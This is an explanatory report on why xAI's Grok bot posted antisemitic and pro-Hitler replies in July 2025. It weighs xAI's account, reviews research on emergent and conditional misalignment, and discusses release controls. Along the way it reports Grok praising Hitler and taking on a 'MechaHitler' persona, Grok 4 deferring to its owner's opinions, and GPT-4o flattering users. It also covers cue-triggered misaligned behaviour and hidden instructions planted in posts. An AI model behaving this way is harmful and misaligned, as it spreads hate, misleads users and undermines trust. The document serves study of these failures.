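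Two other observations support xAI's account. Users reported that only the public bot had gone wrong, and xAI said that its other services were unaffected, which is consistent with a fault in the bot's own code. The timing also fits. If the bot was copying the posts around it, its replies would become extreme only after those posts did, and the posts got much worse during the day. At 7:53 on the Tuesday morning, almost nine hours after the update, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, was still writing about the bot's replies on Democrats and reported nothing about Hitler.

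### What the code update does not explain

The code update cannot have caused the weekend replies. The bot named Jewish executives about 49 hours before the update went live. Its first answer about Hollywood, its replies about Democrats and its reply in Musk's voice also came before the update. xAI mentioned none of these in its statement. Someone who read only the statement would think the bot had behaved normally until 11 PM on Monday.

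Going by the available dates, the change to the published prompt does not explain the Hollywood replies either. Wired dates the change to Sunday 6 July, while Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the non-profit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it came on Monday. Both dates are later than the Saturday evening exchange. Under the reply about Democrats, a user quoted by thezvi commented that the published prompts had not changed, and guessed that the replies differed because of the material the bot was retrieving. However, xAI updated the public copy by hand, so it could have been using the new prompt before publishing it.

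So something else had already shifted the bot towards antisemitic tropes before the instructions were appended. Those instructions may still explain why it went on to praise Hitler. That was a large escalation, although some of it must be due to users, who tried much harder to provoke the bot once they had seen what it would do.

The instructions were also old, which is another problem for xAI's explanation. xAI had presumably used them before retiring them, and at least one, about being "extremely skeptical" and not deferring to mainstream media, was in the prompt it published in May. Nobody reported Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" then. If xAI had once used all three of the lines it blamed without such results, something else must have changed by July to make them dangerous. xAI did not say when it had used them, or whether it had ever used them together.

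xAI's ablations do not establish its claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". An ablation shows what a line does while everything else stays the same, including the model, the published prompt and the search results. If the fault stopped once xAI removed the three lines, the lines were necessary for it, but other things may have been necessary too. To rule out the model, xAI would have had to try the same lines on a different one, and it reported no such test. It also did not say how many threads it used or how often the fault occurred with each line present. Even the wording of the lines is uncertain, because one passage that xAI put in quotation marks, "follow the tone and context", does not appear in its own list of the appended instructions.

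xAI's account only partly explains the Steinberg reply. The user's question was not hostile, so the malice in the reply must have come from somewhere else, most likely from posts by and about the troll account, which several users believed the bot was drawing on. xAI said the update made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", which could include posts found by search. But the three lines it blamed are about matching the post that the bot is answering.

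One of the lines that xAI did not blame required the bot to mention any news or world event related to the post. That could explain why a question about an unknown woman in uniform produced an answer about the Texas floods.

### The "politically incorrect" line

Before xAI published its explanation, most observers blamed the prompt it had posted on GitHub that weekend. xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and another to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Willison guessed that these two instructions had caused the posts.

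Willison then added an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt. Bicking argued that other companies' models do not produce Nazi content or rape fantasies after a small edit to their instructions, so even if the edit had triggered Grok's posts, the real fault was xAI's looser approach to safety. thezvi had made a similar point about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Neither of them ran a test, but the argument is persuasive, and it still holds after xAI's explanation. The appended lines are more dangerous than the published one because they tell the model to imitate its surroundings. But any company might write such lines for a chatty social media account, and a model firmly trained not to praise Hitler should be able to follow them without praising him.

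xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the bot's prompt on 8 July, as NPR reported. It soon reappeared elsewhere. By 11 July it was in the prompt for Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it there again after the fixes of 15 July.

xAI did not explain why it removed the line or why it restored it. The simplest explanation is that staff deleted the most suspicious line while they were still looking for the cause, then restored it once their experiments pointed to other lines. xAI also had a political reason to want the line, since Musk had been demanding a less "woke" Grok for weeks and the line probably helped. The *New York Times* repeatedly asked Grok a standard set of political questions, and heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following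 Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the answers had grown more conservative since May, jumped to the left just after the Hitler posts and moved back within days. That pattern matches the removal and return of the line, although xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 during the same days.

These two readings are compatible. If xAI's experiments were sound, the line shifted Grok's political answers without producing the "MechaHitler" posts, and the company had no technical reason to remove it. In the days that followed, Grok 4 ran with the line in its prompt and produced no comparable posts. This suggests that the line was not enough to cause the July posts on its own. It could still have contributed, because on 8 July the bot was probably following both the published line and the appended ones.

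### What Musk said

On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This agrees with the part of xAI's explanation about reinforcing users' leanings. It fairly describes the gangster-film post, but not the first Steinberg reply, which answered an ordinary question. It also leaves open why Grok was so compliant. Instructions can encourage a model to please people, but how far it will go depends largely on training.

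Musk came closer to admitting this three days later, in posts of 12 July reproduced in Maginative (2025). He called it surprisingly hard to avoid both a left-wing Grok and "mechahitler". He wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is a model after its main training but before a company adapts it to a product. Musk expected xAI's next foundation model to be much better because the company was choosing its training material more carefully.

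xAI had published its statement only hours earlier, and in it had said that the fault was independent of the model. The two accounts can be reconciled if the appended lines set off the outburst and the model's training determined what came out. Musk may also have been talking about Grok 4, which by then had problems of its own. Even so, the owner of the company was saying in public that the prompt alone could not keep Grok between two extremes. Bicking's objection had been much the same.

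There is no evidence that Musk wanted the posts, although he had openly asked for a Grok that was less deferential to the media and to liberal opinion. Some commentators suggested that the posts were what he wanted. thezvi disagreed, arguing that a chatbot praising Hitler embarrassed him and alienated powerful people, and that xAI took it offline within a day.

### Grok 4's surname and its searches for Musk's opinions

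xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July, and within a few days users had found two new faults. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 Heavy answered "Hitler", which xAI put down to the "MechaHitler" meme in its search results. News about one model's failure had become source material for the next.

The other fault was that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views when asked for its own. Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. The model searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza, and used what it found in its answer. The Decoder describes similar searches on abortion and immigration, but the model did not look up Musk's views when asked for the best type of mango. It also gave a longer answer from a range of sources, instead of turning to Musk's posts, when the question was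 whom "one" should support rather than whom "you" support.

Grok 4's published prompt contained no instruction to do this. Willison's explanation was that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and inferred that Musk's opinions were a guide to its own. xAI confirmed most of this. The company wrote that when someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said.

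xAI now told the model to distrust outside sources about its identity and to base its answers on "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. On 13 July, The Decoder spotted a developer's note that xAI had added to the prompt, saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The company evidently regarded the prompt edits as temporary and the training as the source of the behaviour.

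The two faults are much milder than the posts of 8 July, but they are useful evidence about those posts. They show a Grok model's training and search results combining to produce behaviour that nobody had written into its instructions.

### Ranking the explanations

The appended instructions are the best-supported explanation for the events of 8 July. xAI published their text and the time they went live, so its own staff could have contradicted a false account. The effect xAI describes matches what users saw, and the posts stopped when xAI took the bot down. However, all the experimental evidence comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming forgotten code rather than its model or its owner's politics.

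Provocation by users is almost as well documented but explains less. It accounts for the subject and obscenity of many posts, but people had been trying to make Grok say outrageous things since its launch and had never been this successful. In 2016, users similarly baited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, into praising Hitler within a day of its release. Microsoft apologised and blamed itself as well as the users, since a company that puts a chatbot on a public network has to expect users to provoke it.

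A third explanation is that Grok had come to trust posts on X too much. Wyatt Walls, whose screenshots had exposed the line about Musk and Trump in February, noticed that xAI's prompt edit of 6 July not only gave Grok permission to be politically incorrect but also removed lines telling it to be cautious about X posts and web search results. thezvi agreed that treating individual posts as reliable sources would explain some of what happened. This is the best available explanation of why Grok repeated a troll account's story about the floods as fact, and it is consistent with xAI's use of the word "susceptible". The removed lines could have worked together with the appended ones, but nobody outside xAI has tested this explanation.

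The published "politically incorrect" line ranks below these as a cause, because it was in place for about two days before the worst posts and xAI used it again without the same result.

Fine-tuning is harder to rank because the evidence for it is indirect. Musk had asked users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on, and he announced an improvement the day before the Hollywood replies, when no change to the published prompt had yet appeared. Laboratory work has shown that narrow training on bad examples can make a model express extreme views much more broadly, and thezvi suspected that a similar effect had played a large part. A change in training would also explain why old instructions had a new effect. However, the private version of Grok seemed normal. Fine-tuning is therefore a plausible background condition for the 8 July posts but a weak explanation of what triggered them.

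This is one of two leading explanations for the weekend replies. The other is a change in which sources the bot's search preferred. The Heritage Foundation appeared in the bot's criticism of both Democrats and Trump, which looks more like a new preference among sources than a new political loyalty. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and xAI has never said what it improved on 4 July.

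A variant of the training explanation is that the bot was already running Grok 4. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read attributes this theory to Walls, who connected the reply about Epstein in Musk's voice with Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions. The two behaviours are similar. The bot called itself Grok 3 when it disowned the Hitler post, but a model's statements about itself are poor evidence either way. If Walls is right, the theory helps explain the weekend's posts, but the appended instructions are still the most likely reason the posts became so much worse on the Tuesday.

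Hidden text in users' posts has the least support as a general cause. It could have produced individual replies. thezvi describes a user known as Pliny the Liberator planting instructions that same week that made the bot list accounts with absurd follower counts. But the bot abused different people in several languages and many separate threads, some started by users who were clearly dismayed by the answers. xAI could read the full text of every thread and would have gained from blaming saboteurs, yet it did not mention hidden instructions.

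## Experiments on how instructions and training shift a model's views

xAI's own ablations are the only known experiments on the appended instructions as they ran in the @grok bot, and the company published no data from them. Outsiders have tested Grok's other prompts, however, and have run related experiments on other companies' models. Their results make it easy to believe that a few lines changed the bot's politics. They also suggest that a few lines would not have made it praise Hitler unless something in its training had prepared the way.

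### The New York Times test of Grok's published prompts

In September 2025 the *New York Times* published a test of how xAI's prompt edits had changed Grok's political answers. Reporters used 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. They put the questions to Grok through xAI's developer interface, each time supplying a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date, to recreate how Grok would have answered in May or early July. They analysed thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

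By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes these results from the *Times*. So Grok's position stayed the same on at most about six questions. The Decoder wrote that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, but this omits that its answers there had moved further left. heise also reports that the gap between subjects had widened.

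Some of Grok's answers changed a great deal. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, which permitted "politically incorrect" claims, it linked the left to more violent incidents. In June the live bot had told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. The Decoder notes that several studies support that claim. On 8 July, the day xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

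A version of Grok that xAI offers to businesses without these instructions answered the same questions much more neutrally, about as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini did. This was the most useful comparison, and it is good evidence that much of the slant came from the prompt. The Decoder does not say whether the reporters used one model throughout. If they did, the wording caused all the shifts, but if they switched to Grok 4 after its release on 9 July, the new model may have contributed to the later ones.

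A third of the answers moved left, although Musk wanted the opposite. One possible reason is that an instruction to be independent or well substantiated has no fixed political direction. Another is that models react to almost any edit to a prompt. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reviews studies in which changes to wording, formatting or even politeness altered a model's output, including its answers to political questions. It also cites work by Törnberg and Schimmel in which a model's political scores shifted when the person asking the same questions stated a different identity. A test therefore needs a neutral edit for comparison, to separate a shift caused by an instruction's meaning from one that any edit might cause.

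Grok is "not that easy to control", according to Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University quoted by eWeek from the *Times*. But xAI could sometimes change a specific answer quickly. When Grok's answer to what most threatens Western civilisation was misinformation, Musk called it an "idiotic response" and promised a correction. By the next morning the answer was low fertility rates, a subject Musk often raises.

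The *Times* test supports xAI's premise that a few lines of instructions can change Grok's answers across many subjects. It cannot show whether such lines could move Grok from giving conservative answers to praising Hitler, because the questions were about policy and did not include the hostile threads Grok was reading on 8 July.

### How search can change the result

Grok's answers also depend on what it retrieves. On 21 October 2026 the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American elections. It asked each question three times, with web search switched on, and told the models not to evade it. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when Grok chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers, or 92 per cent. When GPT-6.1 Sol chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat in 97 per cent of answers.

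Convovo then switched search off and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, compared with 43 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Because this run changed two things, the refusals may not be due only to the loss of search. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) also reports that Grok refused in 27 of 30 cases without web access and drew on conservative sources when it could search. The researchers noticed extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests. Testers therefore cannot be sure that the model receives only the prompt they supply.

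These results come from a much later model, but they make it more plausible that a change in the bot's search, without a new instruction, caused the replies about Hollywood and the Democrats on the weekend before the outburst.

### Telling a model to match its audience

One of the three lines that xAI blamed told Grok to work out a post's tone and reflect it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar instruction, although it mainly studied whether it matters where in its input a model learns who it is talking to. Either the system prompt told the model that it was talking to, say, a socialist, or the user wrote "I am a socialist" or the equivalent. The 50 identities covered politics, religion, ethnicity, health, union membership and sexuality. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences.

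A program scored how negative each description was. If s_ij is the score of the description of group j written for audience i, the bias for group j is the gap between the harshest and the mildest version:

B_j = max_i s_ij − min_i s_ij

Neumann and colleagues averaged this gap over all the groups, then subtracted the average for identities in the user's message from the average for identities in the system prompt. A positive difference means that descriptions varied more with the audience when the system prompt named it than when the user's message did. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Among the smaller models, it ranged from 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to almost exactly zero for GPT-4o mini.

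When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists preserve a status quo that exploits workers. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When users stated these identities themselves, both received a bland paragraph about people in the middle of the political spectrum.

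Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to position, but the wording differed too. Only the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction may have caused the contempt for centrists, regardless of its position. If so, the experiment is closer to the Grok case than its title suggests, because one sentence about suiting the audience made a mainstream model express contempt for the audience's opponents.

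Their second experiment suggests that such an instruction can alter decisions as well as tone. The models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as deciding who should receive an organ transplant. Most models departed further from their usual rankings when the user's identity was in the system prompt than when the user stated it. In the transplant scenario, with a system prompt identifying the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro began to imitate Black American speech and ranked the cases differently than when the user stated the same identity.

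xAI seems to have recognised the danger of imitation. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, list edits that the company made to one of Grok's published prompts between 9 and 15 July 2025. On 15 July it deleted a passage that included "You never parrot the crap from context", which is nearly the reverse of the appended line about tone.

The same paper includes a survey of 109 people who use AI systems. Only 12 per cent did not know that system prompts existed, and respondents worried most that a prompt would build in a biased worldview. The survey measured attitudes and did not test whether people can tell when a company has changed a prompt. According to the paper, users may attribute behaviour caused by the prompt to the model itself.

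### Examples in the context

A model can also adopt a political position from examples, without being told to. In one experiment in *Political Plasticity* (2026), the user's message included four sample questions chosen to push the model in a political direction. The models' answers shifted substantially on economic freedom and much less on personal freedom. GPT-5 and a small version of Google's Gemma 2 were among the models that shifted most. The *Times* also found that Grok's answers moved right mainly on government and the economy, so models' economic opinions may be easier to shift than their social ones.

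A thread on X can affect a model in the same way as these examples. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains why a short passage can have this effect. A base model (also called a foundation model) continues a text by inferring what sort of author would have written it. One such model, Llama 3.1 405B, identified the journalist Timothy B. Lee as the author of an article from 143 words of it, though it could not have seen the article in training. Base models are also good at imitating broad types of character that often appear in their training data, presumably including antisemitic internet trolls.

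This fits xAI's statement that the bot reinforced the leanings of a thread. However, companies train their assistants to stay in one character, and the models in *Political Plasticity* only moved between ordinary political positions. This effect alone therefore doesn't explain why Grok went so much further.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. None of the examples was about politics, but the fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had led to many other kinds. In a write-up of an interview with Owain Evans, who led the team, Qureshi mentions a model that put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner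 party.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe two controls from the original work. Models trained on the same programming requests with secure answers did not become broadly misaligned. Other models were trained on the same insecure code, but in their examples the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. These models also passed the standard tests. The insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause broad misalignment. The misaligned models seem to have learned from examples of an assistant secretly harming its user, and to have generalised that character to other situations.

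The team measured the effect with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, rising to 65 per cent when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble a coding task. Critics object that the highest figures depend on selected questions and on formats close to the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect varied across questions.

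Other researchers have widely reproduced emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work that produced the effect in three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations instead of code. A single "rank-1 adapter", about the smallest add-on that engineers can train for a model, could cause it.

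Such a small change probably has broad effects because the model already contains the character and training only makes it more active. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that emergent misalignment is controlled by a "misaligned persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a concept. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict how it would score on particular questions afterwards, which also suggests that fine-tuning draws on existing tendencies.

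If xAI trained Grok on the "politically incorrect" claims that Musk had asked X users for, that training could have caused emergent misalignment. A particular kind of person posts conspiracy theories about vaccines, and a model that learned to post them might also take on that person's other opinions. But nobody outside xAI knows whether it used the material. The experiments also used answers that harmed the user or were plainly bad advice, so they don't show that blunt political claims would have the same effect.

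### Models that look normal until a cue appears

Dubiński and colleagues found that training can make a model misaligned in some contexts even when it passes the usual tests. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The fact that the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public bot praised Hitler is therefore weaker evidence against a fault in training than it seems.

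They found the same pattern when they trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o appeared safe in the standard test, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt told it to format them as code. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.2 per cent. Further training on 10,000 good examples nearly removed the problem in a model first trained only on insecure code, but 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned under the coding prompt.

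The bot and the app could therefore have run on the same damaged model, with the cue appearing only in the bot's prompt and threads. The earlier comparison between the two products does not rule this out, but there is no direct evidence that Grok had such a fault.

### A Hitler persona from harmless facts

Another experiment by Betley's group is closer in content to "MechaHitler". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer (Wagner). Each answer was harmless by itself. All 90 questions included the same unusual formatting instruction, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples without the instruction.

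Without the formatting instruction, the model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. Dubiński and colleagues report that with the instruction, 31 per cent of its answers to "What is your name?" contained "Hitler", and 11 per cent of its answers to the eight open questions were misaligned. The model had evidently linked the facts to Hitler and adopted the rest of his character.

The system prompt instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the first figure to 69 per cent, while telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying lowered it to zero. Neither instruction mentions Hitler or politics, so a company that reviewed them only by reading them would have had no reason to expect these results.

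Unlike the model in the experiment, Grok got the name "MechaHitler" from users, and xAI has never reported any training data containing a hidden biography. But the experiment shows that a persona can come with opinions that nobody put in the training examples, which could help explain why Grok kept the name once it had accepted it.

### The nearest thing to a rerun

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a system prompt made from two of the three lines that xAI had blamed, one about causing offence and one about matching a post's tone. The prompt's wording matches the lines that Willison (2025) reprinted from xAI's statement.

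The researchers gave this prompt to three versions of GPT-4.1: one with no extra training, one trained on secure code, and one trained on insecure code. Every example in the insecure code training had the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This technique is meant to limit the damage from bad training data, because the model can learn to connect the bad behaviour with that sentence and behave well without it. The researchers trained eight copies and collected 100 answers to each of the eight open questions.

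The first two versions showed no misalignment when given the xAI lines. The third showed especially high rates of misalignment, although the prompt did not mention malice or code. Across all the prompts tested on it, rates reached as high as 31 per cent. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which echoes xAI's slogan for Grok, produced misaligned answers.

This is the best available evidence on how the appended instructions could have worked. The same words had a large effect on a model with a particular training history but no visible effect on an ordinary model. That supports Ian Bicking's objection to blaming the prompt alone. It also suggests why old instructions could become dangerous in July. If xAI had retrained Grok since last using them, they could have had a new effect.

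But the test left out much of what xAI said had happened. The prompt lacked the third line, about replying like a human. More importantly, there was no hostile thread, so GPT-4.1 had only a neutral question to work from when following the instruction to reflect the tone of "the post". The good behaviour of the untouched model therefore does not show that the lines were harmless, because xAI blamed them for making the bot copy what was around it. The third version's training was also deliberately extreme, and xAI is not known to have done anything similar.

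### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full appended block on Grok 3 or any other model, using the threads in which the bot went wrong. Such a test could check the judgement in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a combination of causes, including training data, was more likely than a faulty prompt alone.

The experiment would need Grok 3 as it was in July 2025, along with models from several other companies. Later versions of Grok are poor substitutes because their training data may include accounts of "MechaHitler". Because live search could also return such accounts, and because of Convovo's results, the experimenters would have to replace it with a fixed set of posts and articles from before 8 July.

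Including or omitting each of three lines gives eight combinations. Testing each combination with and without the published "politically incorrect" line gives 16 prompts, all of which would keep the other eight appended lines. Two more prompts would serve as controls, one with the whole block removed and one with harmless lines of the same length in its place.

The experimenters would then test each prompt in several contexts. One would be the thread under Andrew Torba's post, up to the question about which historical figure could "deal with this problem". A second would place the same question in a polite thread. A third would include the bot's first reply about Hitler, to measure how much that reply made the next answer worse. The experimenters could also repeat the question about the woman in the TikTok screenshot, with and without the troll account's posts among the search results. People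 who did not know which prompt had produced a reply would judge whether it was hateful.

Such an experiment would need many answers to detect rare hateful replies. If one reply in a thousand were hateful, a sample of 800 answers, the number that Dubiński and colleagues drew from each copy of a model under each prompt, would contain none about 45 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the experimenters would need about 3,000 answers for each combination of prompt and context. Even at that rate, the bot would produce roughly 400 hateful posts in the 16 hours for which the appended instructions were live, assuming the volume of requests it handled in late August 2025.

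The competing explanations predict different results:

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The three lines produce hateful replies in every model | xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the model |
| The three lines produce them in Grok 3 but not in other models | Grok's training made it vulnerable and the lines set it off |
| Hostile threads produce them with or without the lines | Users' provocation, and a model that gave in to it |
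| They appear only when the search results include the troll's posts | Too much trust in posts on X |
| The "politically incorrect" line produces them without the appended block | The published prompt, which most observers blamed at first |

The experiment could produce more than one of these results, since the causes may have worked together. Outsiders could run most of it on other models today, using the text xAI published. To run it on Grok, they would need the July version of the model, the complete threads and the search results the bot received. xAI had all three when it ran its ablations, and it could settle much of the question by publishing how often each combination of lines produced a hateful reply.

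## How changes to Grok were reviewed, tested, watched and reversed

A new system prompt takes effect with the next reply, so an operator has little time to catch a bad one after release. Most of the protection has to come from release controls, the checks made before and after a change reaches users. A careful operator restricts who can edit the prompt, has a second person approve each edit and runs automatic tests on the finished text. It then applies the change to a small share of replies, monitors the results and keeps the previous version ready to restore.

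In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review. In July, by xAI's account, nobody evaded the controls, but the engineers who released the update did not foresee that it would bring back eleven old instructions. Stricter review would probably have prevented the May failure, but it might not have prevented the July one.

### Write access and review

Restricting write access prevents most of a company's staff from editing the live prompt, but it does not stop a careless or determined person who has permission. Review is meant to guard against that person, but people can forget or ignore it unless the software blocks each edit until a second person has approved it.

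By Babuschkin's account, xAI had no such barrier in February, when an employee added the line about Musk and Trump without asking anyone. A colleague who read the line would have seen at once what it did, but one who shared the employee's loyalties might still have approved it.

By May the company did have a review procedure. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI did not explain how. Someone might have edited the prompt directly on the servers, used an emergency override, or approved their own change. Each would need a different fix, so outsiders cannot judge whether the extra checks xAI promised were the right ones.

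In all three cases, it would have helped to run a simple program that compares the live prompt with the last approved version every minute and alerts staff if they differ. It would have raised an alarm soon after 3:15 AM on 14 May, unless the person who changed the prompt could also alter the approved copy.

The problem in the July update was much harder to spot by reading the code. Reviewers usually look at a "diff", which shows only the lines that a change adds or removes. The eleven instructions were already in retired code, so the diff probably did not include them, and a reviewer would have had to work out that the new code would activate the old. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the update. Its engineers could have avoided the problem by deleting the old code when they stopped using it, but they deleted it only after Grok's July posts.

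### Tests on the assembled prompt

Tests can reveal effects that nobody would predict from reading the instructions, but they need to run on the whole prompt, including everything the surrounding code adds. In July, a test of only the published template would have missed the appended lines.

xAI described its testing in the statement of 11 July. When the company has a new model, staff first test it alone, then connect it to the bot and test the two together. The second round includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and it tries out the bot's own prompt on the range of "personas" found on X. That range ought to include trolls and antisemites. But xAI described these tests as steps in introducing a new model, whereas the update of 7 July altered the code around an existing one. The company also wrote that it follows "standard procedures" before any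 change to the bot. It did not say whether this update had gone through them.

Staff might have skipped the tests because they did not see the update as changing the bot's behaviour. Or they might have run them in a setting where the retired code stayed inactive, or on threads that were too polite to provoke the fault. xAI was capable of running a suitable test, since by 11 July its staff had simulated the threads in which the bot had gone wrong to confirm that the repair worked.

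The May fault would have been far easier to find. The altered prompt put South Africa into answers about baseball and television, so a few dozen everyday questions would probably have exposed it. The line added to the prompt in February would have been harder to catch with automatic tests, because Grok's answers stayed polite and on topic. A tester would have needed to ask about misinformation on X and compare the answer with a record of Grok's earlier ones.

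The choice of test threads can matter more than their number. As an illustration, take a fault that appears in 0.1 per cent of threads and that testers always recognise. The chance that n random threads reveal it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

which gives the same 95 per cent for 3,000 threads as in the proposed experiment on the appended instructions. Now suppose that the fault appears only in hostile threads, that these make up 1 per cent of all threads, and that one in ten of them sets it off. The overall rate is still 0.1 per cent, so 3,000 representative threads are still enough. But testers who leave out hostile threads, perhaps because they wrote the tests with ordinary users in mind, will not find the fault even with a million threads. Testers who use only hostile threads need just 30 of them for a 96 per cent chance.

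### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator applies a change to a small share of traffic and extends it only if nothing goes wrong, which limits the harm from faults not found in testing. xAI has not mentioned a staged release for the February, May or July change, and its July statement gives a single time for the update going live.

A second illustration shows how much a staged release could have saved. The appended instructions were live for 16.2 hours. If they affected every reply, a trial on 1 per cent of replies for two hours would have cut exposure by a factor of

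(16.2 × 1) / (2 × 0.01) = 810

assuming that requests arrive at a steady rate.

However, a trial this small could easily miss the fault. At the volume of late August 2025, the bot would post only about 520 replies during the trial. If one reply in a thousand were hateful, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 40 per cent. The real bot also became worse as hostile users discovered what it would say, and a two-hour trial starting at 11 PM would have ended before most of them were awake. At that rate, a 24-hour trial on 1 per cent of replies would produce about six hateful ones on average, and it would still cut exposure more than 60-fold. The two-hour trial's one advantage is that a few people could read all 520 replies.

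### Monitoring and rollback

In both February and May, users and reporters drew public attention to the fault before xAI did. In May the company promised a team on duty around the clock. In July it said that technical staff monitor the bot and that feedback from users is "a significant help", but it did not say whether that team had started work.

xAI says its staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. Even if that was as late as noon, they took more than three hours to disable the bot. The reply naming Jewish executives had appeared about 65 hours before the shutdown. xAI has not said whether its staff saw that reply. They might have seen it and not treated it as a fault, since Musk had spent weeks asking for Grok to be less careful about giving offence. Monitoring works only if staff know what counts as a failure, and Musk's public demands made that harder to define.

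Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, should have been simple in May because the change was a few lines of text. In July the staff did not know the cause, and switching the bot off was a sensible way to stop the harm while they looked for it. Restoring Monday afternoon's version would have removed the appended instructions, but the bot had already given its answers about Hollywood by then. So xAI would have had to restore a version from before the weekend, and it might not have known which one was safe.

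Emergency repairs need the same controls as other changes. xAI edited its published prompts on 6 and 8 July. According to The Decoder, it edited them again on 11 July, telling Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and restored an earlier prompt on 15 July. The company has published no test results for any of these versions. It wrote on 11 July that it had introduced "additional observability systems and pre-release processes", but did not describe them.

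### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Less than three months before Grok praised Hitler, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

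OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how a sycophantic update passed review. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal (a score that steers the model towards certain answers) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

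OpenAI's automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in a trial liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

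| | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
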